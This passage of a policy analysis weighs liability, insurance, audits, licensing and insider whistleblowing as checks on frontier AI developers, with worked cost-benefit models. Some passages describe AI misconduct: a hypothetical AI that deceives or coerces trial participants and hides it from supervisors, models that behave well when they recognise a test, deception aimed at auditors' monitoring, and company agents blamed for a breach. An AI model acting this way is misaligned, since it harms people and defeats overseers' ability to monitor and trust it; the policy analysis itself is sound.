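*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) shows that this uncertainty distorts how much care firms take, even if every victim sues and every firm can pay. In the paper's model, a firm minimises C(x) + A(x)·R(x), where x is the firm's level of care, C is the cost of that care, A is the expected harm from accidents and R is the chance that a court will later find the care inadequate.

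Suppose a company can take basic precautions, which cost $10 million and leave $100 million of expected harm, or thorough ones, which cost $45 million and leave $60 million. Thorough precautions are slightly better for society, because precautions and harm together cost $105 million instead of $110 million. If the company knew that a court would demand thorough precautions, it would take them and owe nothing after an accident. But suppose courts are so unpredictable that the company would lose 55% of cases after taking basic precautions and 45% after taking thorough ones. It then expects to pay $65 million in total with basic precautions and $72 million with thorough ones, so it chooses the basic ones.

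Uncertainty can also lead the company to take too much care. If it has a fairly good idea of what courts require, a little extra spending on safety may greatly improve its chance of winning a lawsuit, so it may spend more than the added safety is worth.

Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a field where the legal standard is very uncertain. Frontier AI is similar today, with few court decisions and little agreement on good practice. They find that a safety standard set in advance can correct the distortion this uncertainty causes, and that the standard should be lower than it would be without liability. This gives governments a reason to combine liability with advance standards even for harms that companies can afford to pay for.

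### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil would remove the uncertainty about negligence by applying strict liability to some AI harms. American law already applies it to unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil notes that someone whose dynamite injures a passer-by or whose pet tiger bites a neighbour must pay even if they took reasonable precautions. Under ordinary negligence law, victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. Declining to build the AI does not count as one, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer legal article.

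Strict liability does not help when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. Weil proposes adding punitive damages, payments beyond the victims' losses, when a smaller accident suggests that a catastrophe could easily have happened.

Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which amounts to $2 billion of expected harm. Each victim therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation, so the company pays for the risk while it still has the money.

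These punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, and courts have been reluctant to allow such high multiples. Courts also normally require proof of malice or recklessness, which victims of AI could seldom provide. Weil thinks that courts could change these rules, but that legislatures are more likely to and could announce the change before any accident.

Another objection is that a jury can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates before they have seen how the system fails. This is a fair reply to someone who favours licensing. But a regulator who overestimates a risk can correct the mistake when new evidence arrives, while a company that has already paid $2 billion may not get the money back.

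The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. In the clinical-trial example, $2 billion is the right amount only if every company that takes such a risk ends up in court. If only one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same deterrent effect. Weil concedes that punitive damages would deter poorly if developers expected few of these smaller accidents. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making catastrophes less likely. Weil would therefore base punitive damages on how far preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk, but juries would then have another difficult estimate to make.

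Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until better regulation exists, and worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil answers that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise AI that benefits the public. This works only if governments pay those subsidies. Otherwise, a developer pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit. For this reason, Henry and colleagues advised against adding liability on top of approval when a product's benefits go largely to others.

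Weil also accepts that lawsuits cannot address some harms. If Meta published a model's weights and terrorists used them to build a weapon, Meta might have to pay. But if the weights helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing to release a dangerous model, no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil concludes that open models may need some direct regulation.

### Insurance as a private licence

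Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not release a model unless it could get an affordable policy or show that it had enough money of its own. For the invented company, this would work much like a licence, except that an insurer would review the pathogen test and lose money if it judged the test badly.

Insurance adds little without liability, because a company that does not have to pay for harm has little need for cover (comments published by LawAI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025). But even with liability, insurers can cover only a small part of a catastrophe. Trout estimates that commercial insurers would provide one company with at most about $20 billion, or 2% of a $1 trillion loss. The combined spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers is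 about $1.1 trillion.

Insurers are already withdrawing coverage for ordinary AI risks. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer even if they insured it. They point to cyberattack insurance, where insurers lacked data on past incidents and relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details. Insurers mostly based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so customers that improved their security often saved nothing.

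Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, replies that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and that testing an AI system is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor. Early nuclear insurers had very little data, yet they estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right. The latest government estimate at the time was one for every 20,000 years. Even crude premiums would discourage recklessness if they rose with the scale of a company's activity.

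This shows that insurers can sometimes judge a rare risk better than officials do. It is weaker evidence about AI, which changes much faster than a reactor design. Trout agrees that the market will not solve the problem by itself and suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to monitor them all and pay for shared safety research. If they refused, the government could make cover compulsory. Trout would not let a developer meet that requirement with an insurer it owns, which would be a poor check on its parent.

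*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure losses beyond what private insurers can cover and charge developers premiums based on risk. It argues that this would give developers clearer signals than the punitive damages Weil proposes, which might also violate constitutional limits. If a model had a 0.1% annual chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the premium would be $1 billion a year. But the government would have to estimate that chance in advance, and avoiding such estimates was one of the main attractions of liability.

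An earlier paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes a liability system modeled on the American one for nuclear power. Developers alone would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes, but only up to a limit that insurers could cover. Weil objects to the limit because developers would no longer bear the largest risks. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the public can reasonably accept the remaining risk, but no regulator yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe.

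### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for oversight

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from some liability in exchange for voluntary oversight by private bodies, which the government would authorise and supervise. Once a body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would no longer face injury claims over customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies could compete to find better methods, and their oversight could cover a developer's internal models as well as its public ones.

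If a terrorist used the invented company's model to produce a pathogen, this would count as misuse, so a certified company would owe the victims nothing. This exemption would matter less than it seems, because the company could pay for only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe anyway. It would matter more for a cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage, which a large developer could pay in full. The public would then depend on how well the private body had examined the model.

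Developers would also have little reason to volunteer unless they feared lawsuits. A government that wanted Ball's scheme to work might therefore have to strengthen liability before offering protection from it.

### Written warnings

Compulsory reporting can make it profitable for a company not to know about a danger. Strict liability gives the company a reason to find the danger early, because it pays for an accident whether or not it knew of the danger.

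Negligence liability gives mixed incentives, because evidence that a company knew of a danger helps prove it was careless. Suppose an engineer at the invented company wants to write a memo about a weak filter. If the weakness later causes $500 million of harm, the memo would raise the victims' chance of winning in court from 40% to 80%, adding $200 million to the company's expected damages. A manager might ask the engineer to explain the problem by phone instead. A spoken warning is easier to ignore and leaves an insider with less evidence to show an authority.

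Under strict liability, the memo matters less, because the company owes compensation even if it was careful. Weil's punitive damages would make written records risky again. If an internal estimate led a jury to put the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe at 0.2% instead of 0.02%, the award would rise by $1.8 billion, so few companies would want staff to write down such an estimate.

There is evidence of this problem in cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers insurers provide after an incident sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the information helps a later lawsuit. Trout adds that some of these lawyers stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, which then cannot learn from them. Although they disagree about insurance, all three favour laws that make companies disclose more. Trout also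 recommends liability without proof of fault for AI catastrophes, so that insurers concentrate on preventing harm instead of avoiding blame.

### The Senate's "duty of care"

The Senate draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026 includes a "duty of care", a concept from negligence law. This duty would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026).

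In ordinary negligence law, a court usually waits until an injury has occurred to consider whether someone took reasonable care. Under the draft, the secretary could ask the invented company during the six weeks before release what it had done about the pathogen test. The duty would therefore work partly as regulation, and how well it prevented irreversible harm would depend on whether the secretary asked in time.

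Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and Stan noted in mid-September that no text had been published. If Congress left the word undefined, developers would face the kind of uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues studied. Congress could reduce that uncertainty by requiring specific tests as a minimum and leaving further precautions to the general duty.

The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, including the use of AI to design biological weapons. If this extended to state injury law, and Congress gave victims no federal right to sue, the draft could weaken liability for the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. By contrast, a House Democrat has proposed draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. President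 Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, so neither proposal was likely to become law soon.

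## The case for combining insiders with licences

The argument for combining insider disclosure with licensing is that insiders can tell a regulator about a risk, and the regulator can then refuse to license the release. The hypothetical company's employees know about the pathogen test but can't stop the release. Neither the commerce secretary under the Senate draft nor a licensing reviewer would have much reason to ask about the test unless somebody had mentioned it.

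### What a licence does for an insider

Suppose a licence applicant must list every test it has run for dangerous abilities, and a company leaves out its pathogen test. Without this requirement, an employee warning the government would have to argue that the model was dangerous, which some of the company's own experts doubt. With it, the employee only has to say that the list is incomplete. An official who knows no biology can check this by demanding the test records.

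Leaving out the test would also be illegal. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) notes that existing protections often depend on a violation of law, so a licensing law would extend these protections to more reports even if whistleblower law stayed the same. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would protect any employee who reported the omission to the government, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act would cover a confidential report about it. Neither would help an employee who believed the reviewers had misjudged the danger even though the company had disclosed everything. That employee would still need a law that protects reports of danger.

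Licensing also creates an office that can act on insiders' reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Institute for Law & AI told California that handling reports properly may matter even more than protecting the people who make them, and suggested a dedicated office or hotline. A licensing authority would already have an open file on the company when an employee called, and the company could not release the model without the authority's approval.

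Employees have to know that the office exists. One insider told the AI Whistleblower Initiative that they wouldn't try to contact a regulator without knowing the right person or agency. The group suggests making companies prove that their training works, for instance by showing that 90% of a random sample of staff can score 80% on a test about their reporting options. An authority could make such proof a condition of the licence.

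### What an insider does for a licence

If the invented company submitted only its better test results, or supplied a version of the model with stronger filters than the one it plans to sell, a reviewer might not notice, but the staff who ran the tests or built the filters probably would.

According to AIWI, whistleblowers in other industries uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This suggests that tips expose fraud that auditors don't find. But these figures can include only fraud that someone eventually discovered, so they can't show how much insiders miss. A tip about fraud is also still useful a year late, because investigators may be able to recover the money.

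Economic theory gives another reason to use both. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager they monitor, with external auditors, who cost money but don't collude. The best arrangement may add random external audits. In the earlier example, hiding the pathogen test was worthwhile as long as the chance of exposure was below one in three, and twelve unprotected employees created only a 22% chance. If random audits would uncover the omission 20% of the time, the combined chance rises to about 37%, and hiding the test is no longer worthwhile.

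Kofman and Lawarree also find that a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor. An AI company facing the loss of a licence would similarly have more reason to buy an employee's silence with shares or a promotion. Tougher licensing penalties may therefore call for better protection or rewards for insiders.

### A test for adding a licence

Let s be the insider catch rate, the share of dangerous models that insider disclosure stops in time. Let d be the licence catch rate, the share of the remaining dangerous models that a licensing review would stop. In the earlier example of 100 dangerous models, insiders stopped 40 and the licensing review stopped half of the other 60, so s was 40% and d was 50%.

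Now let r be the chance that a new model is dangerous, H the average harm that a dangerous model would do, and C the cost of licensing per model, including delay and wrong refusals. The chance that a model is dangerous and that insiders miss it is r(1 − s). The licence then catches it with probability d and prevents harm of H. Adding a licence therefore pays when

r(1 − s)dH > C.

Suppose r is 1%, H is $1,000 billion, d is 50% and C is $1 billion. That cost could consist of $500 million for a month's delay and another $500 million for a 5% chance of refusing a safe model worth $10 billion to society. If insiders caught nothing, the licence would prevent $5 billion of expected harm per model. This benefit shrinks as insiders catch more dangerous models, but it doesn't fall to the licence's $1 billion cost until they catch 80% of them (s = 80%).

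That standard is demanding because the insider catch rate is the product of three chances, s = k × v × t. Here k is the chance that some insider knows of the danger, v is the chance that an insider who knows speaks up, and t is the chance that someone acts on the warning in time. If the three were equal, each would have to be about 93%.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. The table changes one at a time.

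| Change from the first example | Expected harm prevented per model if insiders catch nothing | Insider catch rate at which the licence stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | 80% |
| r is 5% | $25 billion | 96% |
| r is 0.1% | $0.5 billion | The licence never pays |
| H is $10,000 billion | $50 billion | 98% |
| H is $100 billion | $0.5 billion | The licence never pays |
| d is 80% | $8 billion | 87.5% |
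| d is 20% | $2 billion | 50% |
| C is $100 million | $5 billion | 98% |
| C is $3 billion | $5 billion | 40% |

The licence can cost more than the harm it prevents, even on ordinary assumptions. H is an average, so if a dangerous model had a one-in-ten chance of causing a $1,000 billion catastrophe, H would be $100 billion. The licence would then cost $1 billion per model to prevent at most $500 million of expected harm, even if no insider ever spoke up. Two people can accept the same test and reach opposite conclusions about licensing if one thinks r is 1% and the other thinks it is 0.1%.

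### When each changes the other

The simple test treats s and d as fixed, but a licence may change how well insiders do. If the insider catch rate moves from s to s′ once there is a licence, the extra share of dangerous models stopped is

(s′ − s) + (1 − s′)d.

Multiplying this by rH gives the benefit to compare with C. The next table uses the first example's values of r, H and C, and assumes that insiders alone stop 40% of dangerous models.

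| With a licence | Insider catch rate | Licence catch rate | Dangerous models stopped in all | Benefit of the licence per model, after its $1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders carry on as before | 40% | 50% | 70% | $2 billion |
| The licence makes insiders more effective | 60% | 50% | 80% | $3 billion |
| Reviewers get no help from insiders | 40% | 20% | 52% | $0.2 billion |
| Insiders become complacent | 20% | 50% | 60% | $1 billion |
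| Insiders become complacent and reviewers get no help | 20% | 20% | 36% | −$1.4 billion |

A licence that makes insiders more effective can be worth having even when it fails the simple test. If insiders already caught 85% of dangerous models, the licence would prevent only $750 million of expected harm per model. If it also raised their catch rate to 95%, the total benefit would be $1.25 billion, enough to cover its cost.

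Insiders raise d when they know something that would not stop a release by itself but is useful to reviewers. For example, a contractor may know that the company ran a test twice but not know either result, and a reviewer who is told this can demand both results. With some models, though, nobody in the company has noticed the danger, so reviewers have to look for it without insiders' help.

The most worrying possibility is that a licence makes staff complacent. An employee may assume that the authority has seen the pathogen result and decided it was acceptable, or a manager may answer every concern by pointing to the licence. If staff trust a weak review, more dangerous models reach the public than if there were no licence, as the bottom row of the table shows. One remedy is to tell employees what the company submitted, so that they can see what is missing.

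### Auditors with deep access

Several designs fall between relying on insiders and setting up a full licensing agency. One is to have independent auditors examine a company and its models using non-public information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit, which differ mainly in how much auditors must rely on what the company tells them.

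| Level | Length and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model and a limited set of documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months; internal records, interviews with staff and the model without its safeguards | Carelessness, and selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
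| 3 | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; also surprise inspections, hardware checks and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

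Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, but even several million dollars is small compared with the $500 million cost of a month's delay. A deeper audit that runs while the company is still developing its model could raise d a lot with almost no increase in C.

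First-level auditors of the invented company might find the danger by running their own biology tests, but they would probably not discover that the company had hidden a result. Second-level auditors would repeat some of the company's tests and interview the safety staff. In an interview, an employee who would never call a regulator might well answer a direct question truthfully.

Even good auditors can examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit may find a company's main public product well controlled but miss a riskier internal model, or that the company may change a filter after the audit ends. Staff who use the internal model every day can tell auditors that it exists. To catch deliberate omissions at the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for employees and bounties for revealing theft or unexplained use of computing power. They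 also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do, which would give companies a stronger reason to disclose.

States have begun to build such a system. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first state law requiring third-party audits of large frontier developers (MLex, 2026). California followed in September with two laws on who may carry out AI audits. One sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and the other requires a state register of auditors by January 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

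An audit becomes part of a licence only if an authority can refuse a release because of it, and that takes preparation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules for listing duties without stating what must be in place before audits and other important requirements can take effect. A government that required audits before there were enough competent auditors would get either long delays or superficial reviews.

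### Evaluators inside the company

On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced the Assure Act, which would put third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies. The proposal would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

An evaluator based at the invented company could learn of the pathogen test the week it happened and see how staff were using the model before release. Employees could mention doubts to the evaluator in conversation, long before they were sure enough to make a formal report. Unlike most employees, the evaluator need not own shares in the company or hope for promotion there.

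Evaluators may come to think like the company's employees, or hope to join them. An evaluator who colludes with the company is no better than Kofman and Lawarree's internal auditor, and costs more. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction. They also want someone other than the audited company to fund audits at the third level and above. Rotating evaluators regularly would help too, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

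### Stop orders triggered by a report

A government could also let companies release models without approval, but give an authority the power to order a pause when it receives a credible report. If an employee of the invented company sent in the pathogen results in week five, the authority could order a 30-day pause while government testers repeated the experiment.

A stop order costs much less than a licence because most releases go ahead untouched. If reports led to a pause in 5% of releases, at $1 billion per pause, the average cost would be $50 million per release. If the power to pause raised the insider catch rate from 40% to 50%, it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm per model in the first example. A licence would still be worth adding, since it would prevent another $2.5 billion for its $1 billion cost. But if only 0.2% of models were dangerous, the stop order would prevent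 $200 million of harm, which is still more than it costs, while the licence would prevent another $500 million, which is less than it costs. A stop order is the better choice when dangerous models are rare and insiders are good at spotting them, though it does nothing about a danger that nobody reports.

The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 came close to this design. The dispute over its evidence shows why a stop order needs a standard of evidence, quick independent testing and an expiry date. Without these, a rival with a weak finding could get a product taken off the market for weeks. Deciding who does the testing may be difficult, and Stan describes it as the main fight over the Senate draft.

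The Assure Act would go further by letting state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal. That could stop a danger in internal use, which a power over releases would not stop. Stopping a system safely also takes planning, and a package of California bills announced the same day would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

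### Licences above a risk threshold

The same test can show which models should need a licence. With s at 40% and the other values from the first example, a licence is worth its cost only for models with more than about a 0.33% chance of being dangerous. Suppose one of ten models has a 5% chance and the other nine have 0.1% each. Licensing all ten would cost $10 billion and prevent $17.7 billion of expected harm, while licensing only the riskiest would cost $1 billion and prevent $15 billion.

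This threshold rises when insiders catch a larger share of dangerous models. If they caught 80%, only models with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous would need a licence. Shavell found that liability can similarly let a regulator set a lower standard of care.

It is difficult to sort the models before anyone has reviewed them. Belfield sorts them by computing power, and wrote in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Companies near the threshold would have a reason to understate how much computing power they used. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre, because a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. An engineer who worked on the run could report it more simply, and could also report that a company had split up its tests to make a model look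 less capable.

### Do extra layers add information?

Critics can object that each new rule adds costs while everyone still relies on the same evidence. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two audit laws partly because they might add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. If a licensing reviewer only reads the company's summary of its own tests, d may be close to zero, and no plausible value of H could justify the delay.

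Extra checks can reduce safety. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might make a nuclear plant less secure: one failure can defeat every layer, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with more and more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons.

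*Redundancy and Reliability* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. When monitors share a task, each puts in less effort as the team grows, and this can outweigh the benefit of adding monitors. Suppose one reviewer working alone would catch 80% of dangerous models. If two reviewers each relax and independently catch only 50%, together they catch 75%.

The best reply comes from the same debate about nuclear guards. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that more guards can cause problems and adds further ways they might. But Bunn points out that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and more guards could still bring a substantial benefit. Insiders and licensing reviewers also differ from each other more than two guards at the same gate do. Reviewers can test the model themselves and compare it with other companies' models,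 while employees know what the company left out of its application. Both groups will contribute more if the authority requires reviewers to run their own tests and tells employees that approval does not settle whether the model is safe.

The objection is much stronger against a second licence than against the first. Suppose insiders and one licence have already stopped 70% of dangerous models, and another state wants its own review of the same evidence. If that review caught 2% of the remaining dangerous models, it would prevent $60 million of expected harm per model, but the extra month of delay would cost $500 million. The second state would do better to accept the first state's audit and spend its money on responding to insiders' reports.

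## Do insiders know of the danger, and will they say so?

In the first worked example of the licensing test, insiders had to catch 80% of dangerous models before a licence stopped being worthwhile. Their catch rate is k × v × t, where k is the chance that some insider knows of the danger, v is the chance that an insider who knows speaks up, and t is the chance that somebody acts on the warning in time. Even if t were 100%, k × v would have to reach 80%. Nobody has measured k or v for frontier AI, but the incidents of 2026 give some idea of k, and research on fraud and workplace safety gives some idea of v.

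### What staff can see

Employees often learn of a problem by doing their jobs. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found that people and organisations with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud at a large American company than those relying on public information. The advantage disappeared when they gave bigger frauds more weight, perhaps because journalists work harder on a bigger story. But journalists can't examine a model that only the company's staff can use, so inside knowledge probably matters more in AI. When a company has tested for a danger and found it, as with the pathogen test, k is close to 100%.

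An insider is less likely to know of the danger when the evidence is spread across teams. Suppose twelve employees know the pathogen result, eight know about a weak filter, and only someone who knows both can see how dangerous the release would be. If both groups are random members of a safety department of 100 people, the chance that at least one person is in both is about 65%. If they are random members of a company of 2,000, it is about 5%. Companies have good reasons to restrict access to information, including preventing spying and leaks, but the same restrictions make it harder for anyone to put the evidence together.

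Departures and reorganisations also affect what insiders know. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of future, more general AI had left. More recently, OpenAI dissolved a seven-person team that promoted its mission of benefiting humanity and moved the members elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Spreading these people across the company could raise k, because they may see more of its work, but it also leaves them with fewer close colleagues who can help them check a suspicion.

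Even safety staff may misread what they see. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models' awareness of being tested was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, staff see nothing to report. Turner, Scorah and Koch add that OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

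Some dangers go unnoticed because nobody looks for them. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap in its filters, and until then its employees had nothing to report. OpenAI staff warned executives about security months before the Hugging Face breach, but the company did not realise its own agents were responsible for the breach until Hugging Face had dealt with it.

These cases are too few to yield a reliable estimate, but they make a k above 90% hard to believe. Suppose a company's tests reveal the danger in 60 of every 100 dangerous models. In another 20, the evidence is split between teams, and someone puts it together half the time. In the remaining 20, nobody has looked, so k is 70%. If the tests reveal the danger in only 40 models and nobody has looked in another 40, k is 50%. The true value could lie outside 50–70%, especially at a company that tests very little.

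### An employee's decision

Let B be the value, in money, that an employee places on preventing the harm, and a the chance that speaking will change the outcome. Let R be the reward the employee expects, and L the expected loss from retaliation. The employee speaks when

aB + R > L.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. Suppose an employee is certain to lose $2 million by speaking, expects no reward and thinks there is a 1% chance of changing the outcome. They will speak only if preventing the harm is worth more than $200 million to them.

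The table shows how large B must be under other assumptions. The last column adds a reward of $140,000, the amount that *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) estimates a whistleblower can expect for exposing fraud against the US government.

| Chance that speaking changes the outcome | Certain to lose $2 million | 25% chance of losing $2 million | 25% chance of losing $2 million, with a $140,000 reward |
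|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 million | $50 million | $36 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $5 million | $3.6 million |
| 50% | $4 million | $1 million | $720,000 |

Raising the chance of success from 1% to 10% encourages employees to speak far more than a reward of this size does. An authority with the power to stop a release would therefore make employees more willing to speak and their warnings more useful.

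In the model, the decision to speak up also depends heavily on concern for other people. Suppose a catastrophe would give the employee a 1% chance of dying, and the employee values their own life at $10 million. If they care about nobody else, B is only $100,000, and they stay silent in every case in the table. Many people choose safety work because they care about strangers, so v is probably higher among them than among employees in general.

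Each witness may be less willing to speak when there are more of them. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this problem the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose each of the twelve employees values preventing the harm at $20 million, would lose $2 million by speaking, and is sure that one report would stop the release. A lone witness would speak. With twelve, each would prefer that a colleague do it, and speaking is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others stay silent is at least 10%. If they all reason alike, each speaks with a probability of about 19%, and the chance that nobody speaks is 8%. With two witnesses, that chance is 1%.

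### Why motives matter

Employees may have other reasons to speak. In *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (2009), Heyes and Kapur compare policies under several psychological theories of what motivates whistleblowers, and find that the best policy depends on which theory is right. They conclude that, in general, a regulator should not set the highest possible penalties or routinely pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

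At the invented company, for example, an employee who wants only to prevent harm might stay silent if a report could lead to a permanent ban on the company's models. If the pathogen result were a false alarm, hundreds of colleagues would have lost their jobs for nothing. The same threat would encourage an employee with a grudge. Someone who mainly wanted a clear conscience might speak whatever the penalty. Officials would probably receive better reports if the penalty were a short pause while they repeated the test, rather than a ban.

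### Who exposes fraud

Dyck and colleagues began with 2,171 class-action lawsuits by American investors between 1996 and 2004. They removed smaller companies, foreign companies and weak claims, which left 216 alleged frauds at companies with more than $750 million in assets. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it.

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each. A well-known whistleblower was not always the first to expose the fraud. Sherron Watkins became famous for exposing Enron, for instance, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*.

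A 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found similar figures. Tips exposed 43% of the 1,921 frauds it covered, and a little over half of those tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed roughly 22% of the frauds. The 40% that AIWI cites for whistleblowers probably includes tips from customers and suppliers.

These percentages measure the share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light, so they don't estimate v, which is the share of employees' secrets that come out. If ten people at each company knew about the fraud and said nothing until a journalist found it, the employees' share would be zero even though k was 100%.

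Dyck and colleagues also compared fraud cases from before and after the reforms that followed the Enron scandal. A new auditing standard gave accountants more responsibility for finding fraud, and the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%. The reforms also gave employees new legal protection, but the researchers found no evidence that this had any effect. This suggests that paying people to look for fraud can work better than protecting employees who happen to see it. The comparison is crude, though, because the scandals of that period changed many things at once.

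### What retaliation costs

In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of the whistleblowers whose names Dyck and colleagues knew, 82% said their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Dey and colleagues point out that this figure comes from only 17 people.

Their own study used more than 5,000 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the US government. More than a third of the employees said they had lost their jobs, and others described harassment, threats or demotion. Only 21% reported no retaliation.

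The lasting losses were smaller than this suggests. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. Up to ten years later, the whistleblowers earned $5,500 to $6,500 a year less, or 7% to 9% less. The researchers had to infer income from the neighbourhoods where people lived, so the estimate is rough. A loss of $6,500 a year for 20 years comes to $130,000, slightly less than the average expected reward. An AI researcher with $2 million in equity at stake could lose about 15 times as much.

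Better evidence that these costs affect v comes from workplace safety. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Employees then filed more safety complaints, and inspectors found more violations. The increase was concentrated at companies where retaliation was more likely, which supports the idea that fear had kept people quiet.

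An official who wants more reports can also advertise. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often don't know a reporting programme exists, or doubt that anyone will investigate. Regulators increasingly issue press releases that promote their programmes and describe how whistleblowers contributed to a case. News of a successful case could make employees aware of the programme and more confident that someone will investigate.

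### Rewards and false reports

Under the False Claims Act, a successful whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Healthcare companies do much of their business with the government, so their employees have a better chance of a reward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in their sample collected an average of $46.7 million, while the average whistleblower in the study by Dey and colleagues could expect $140,000.

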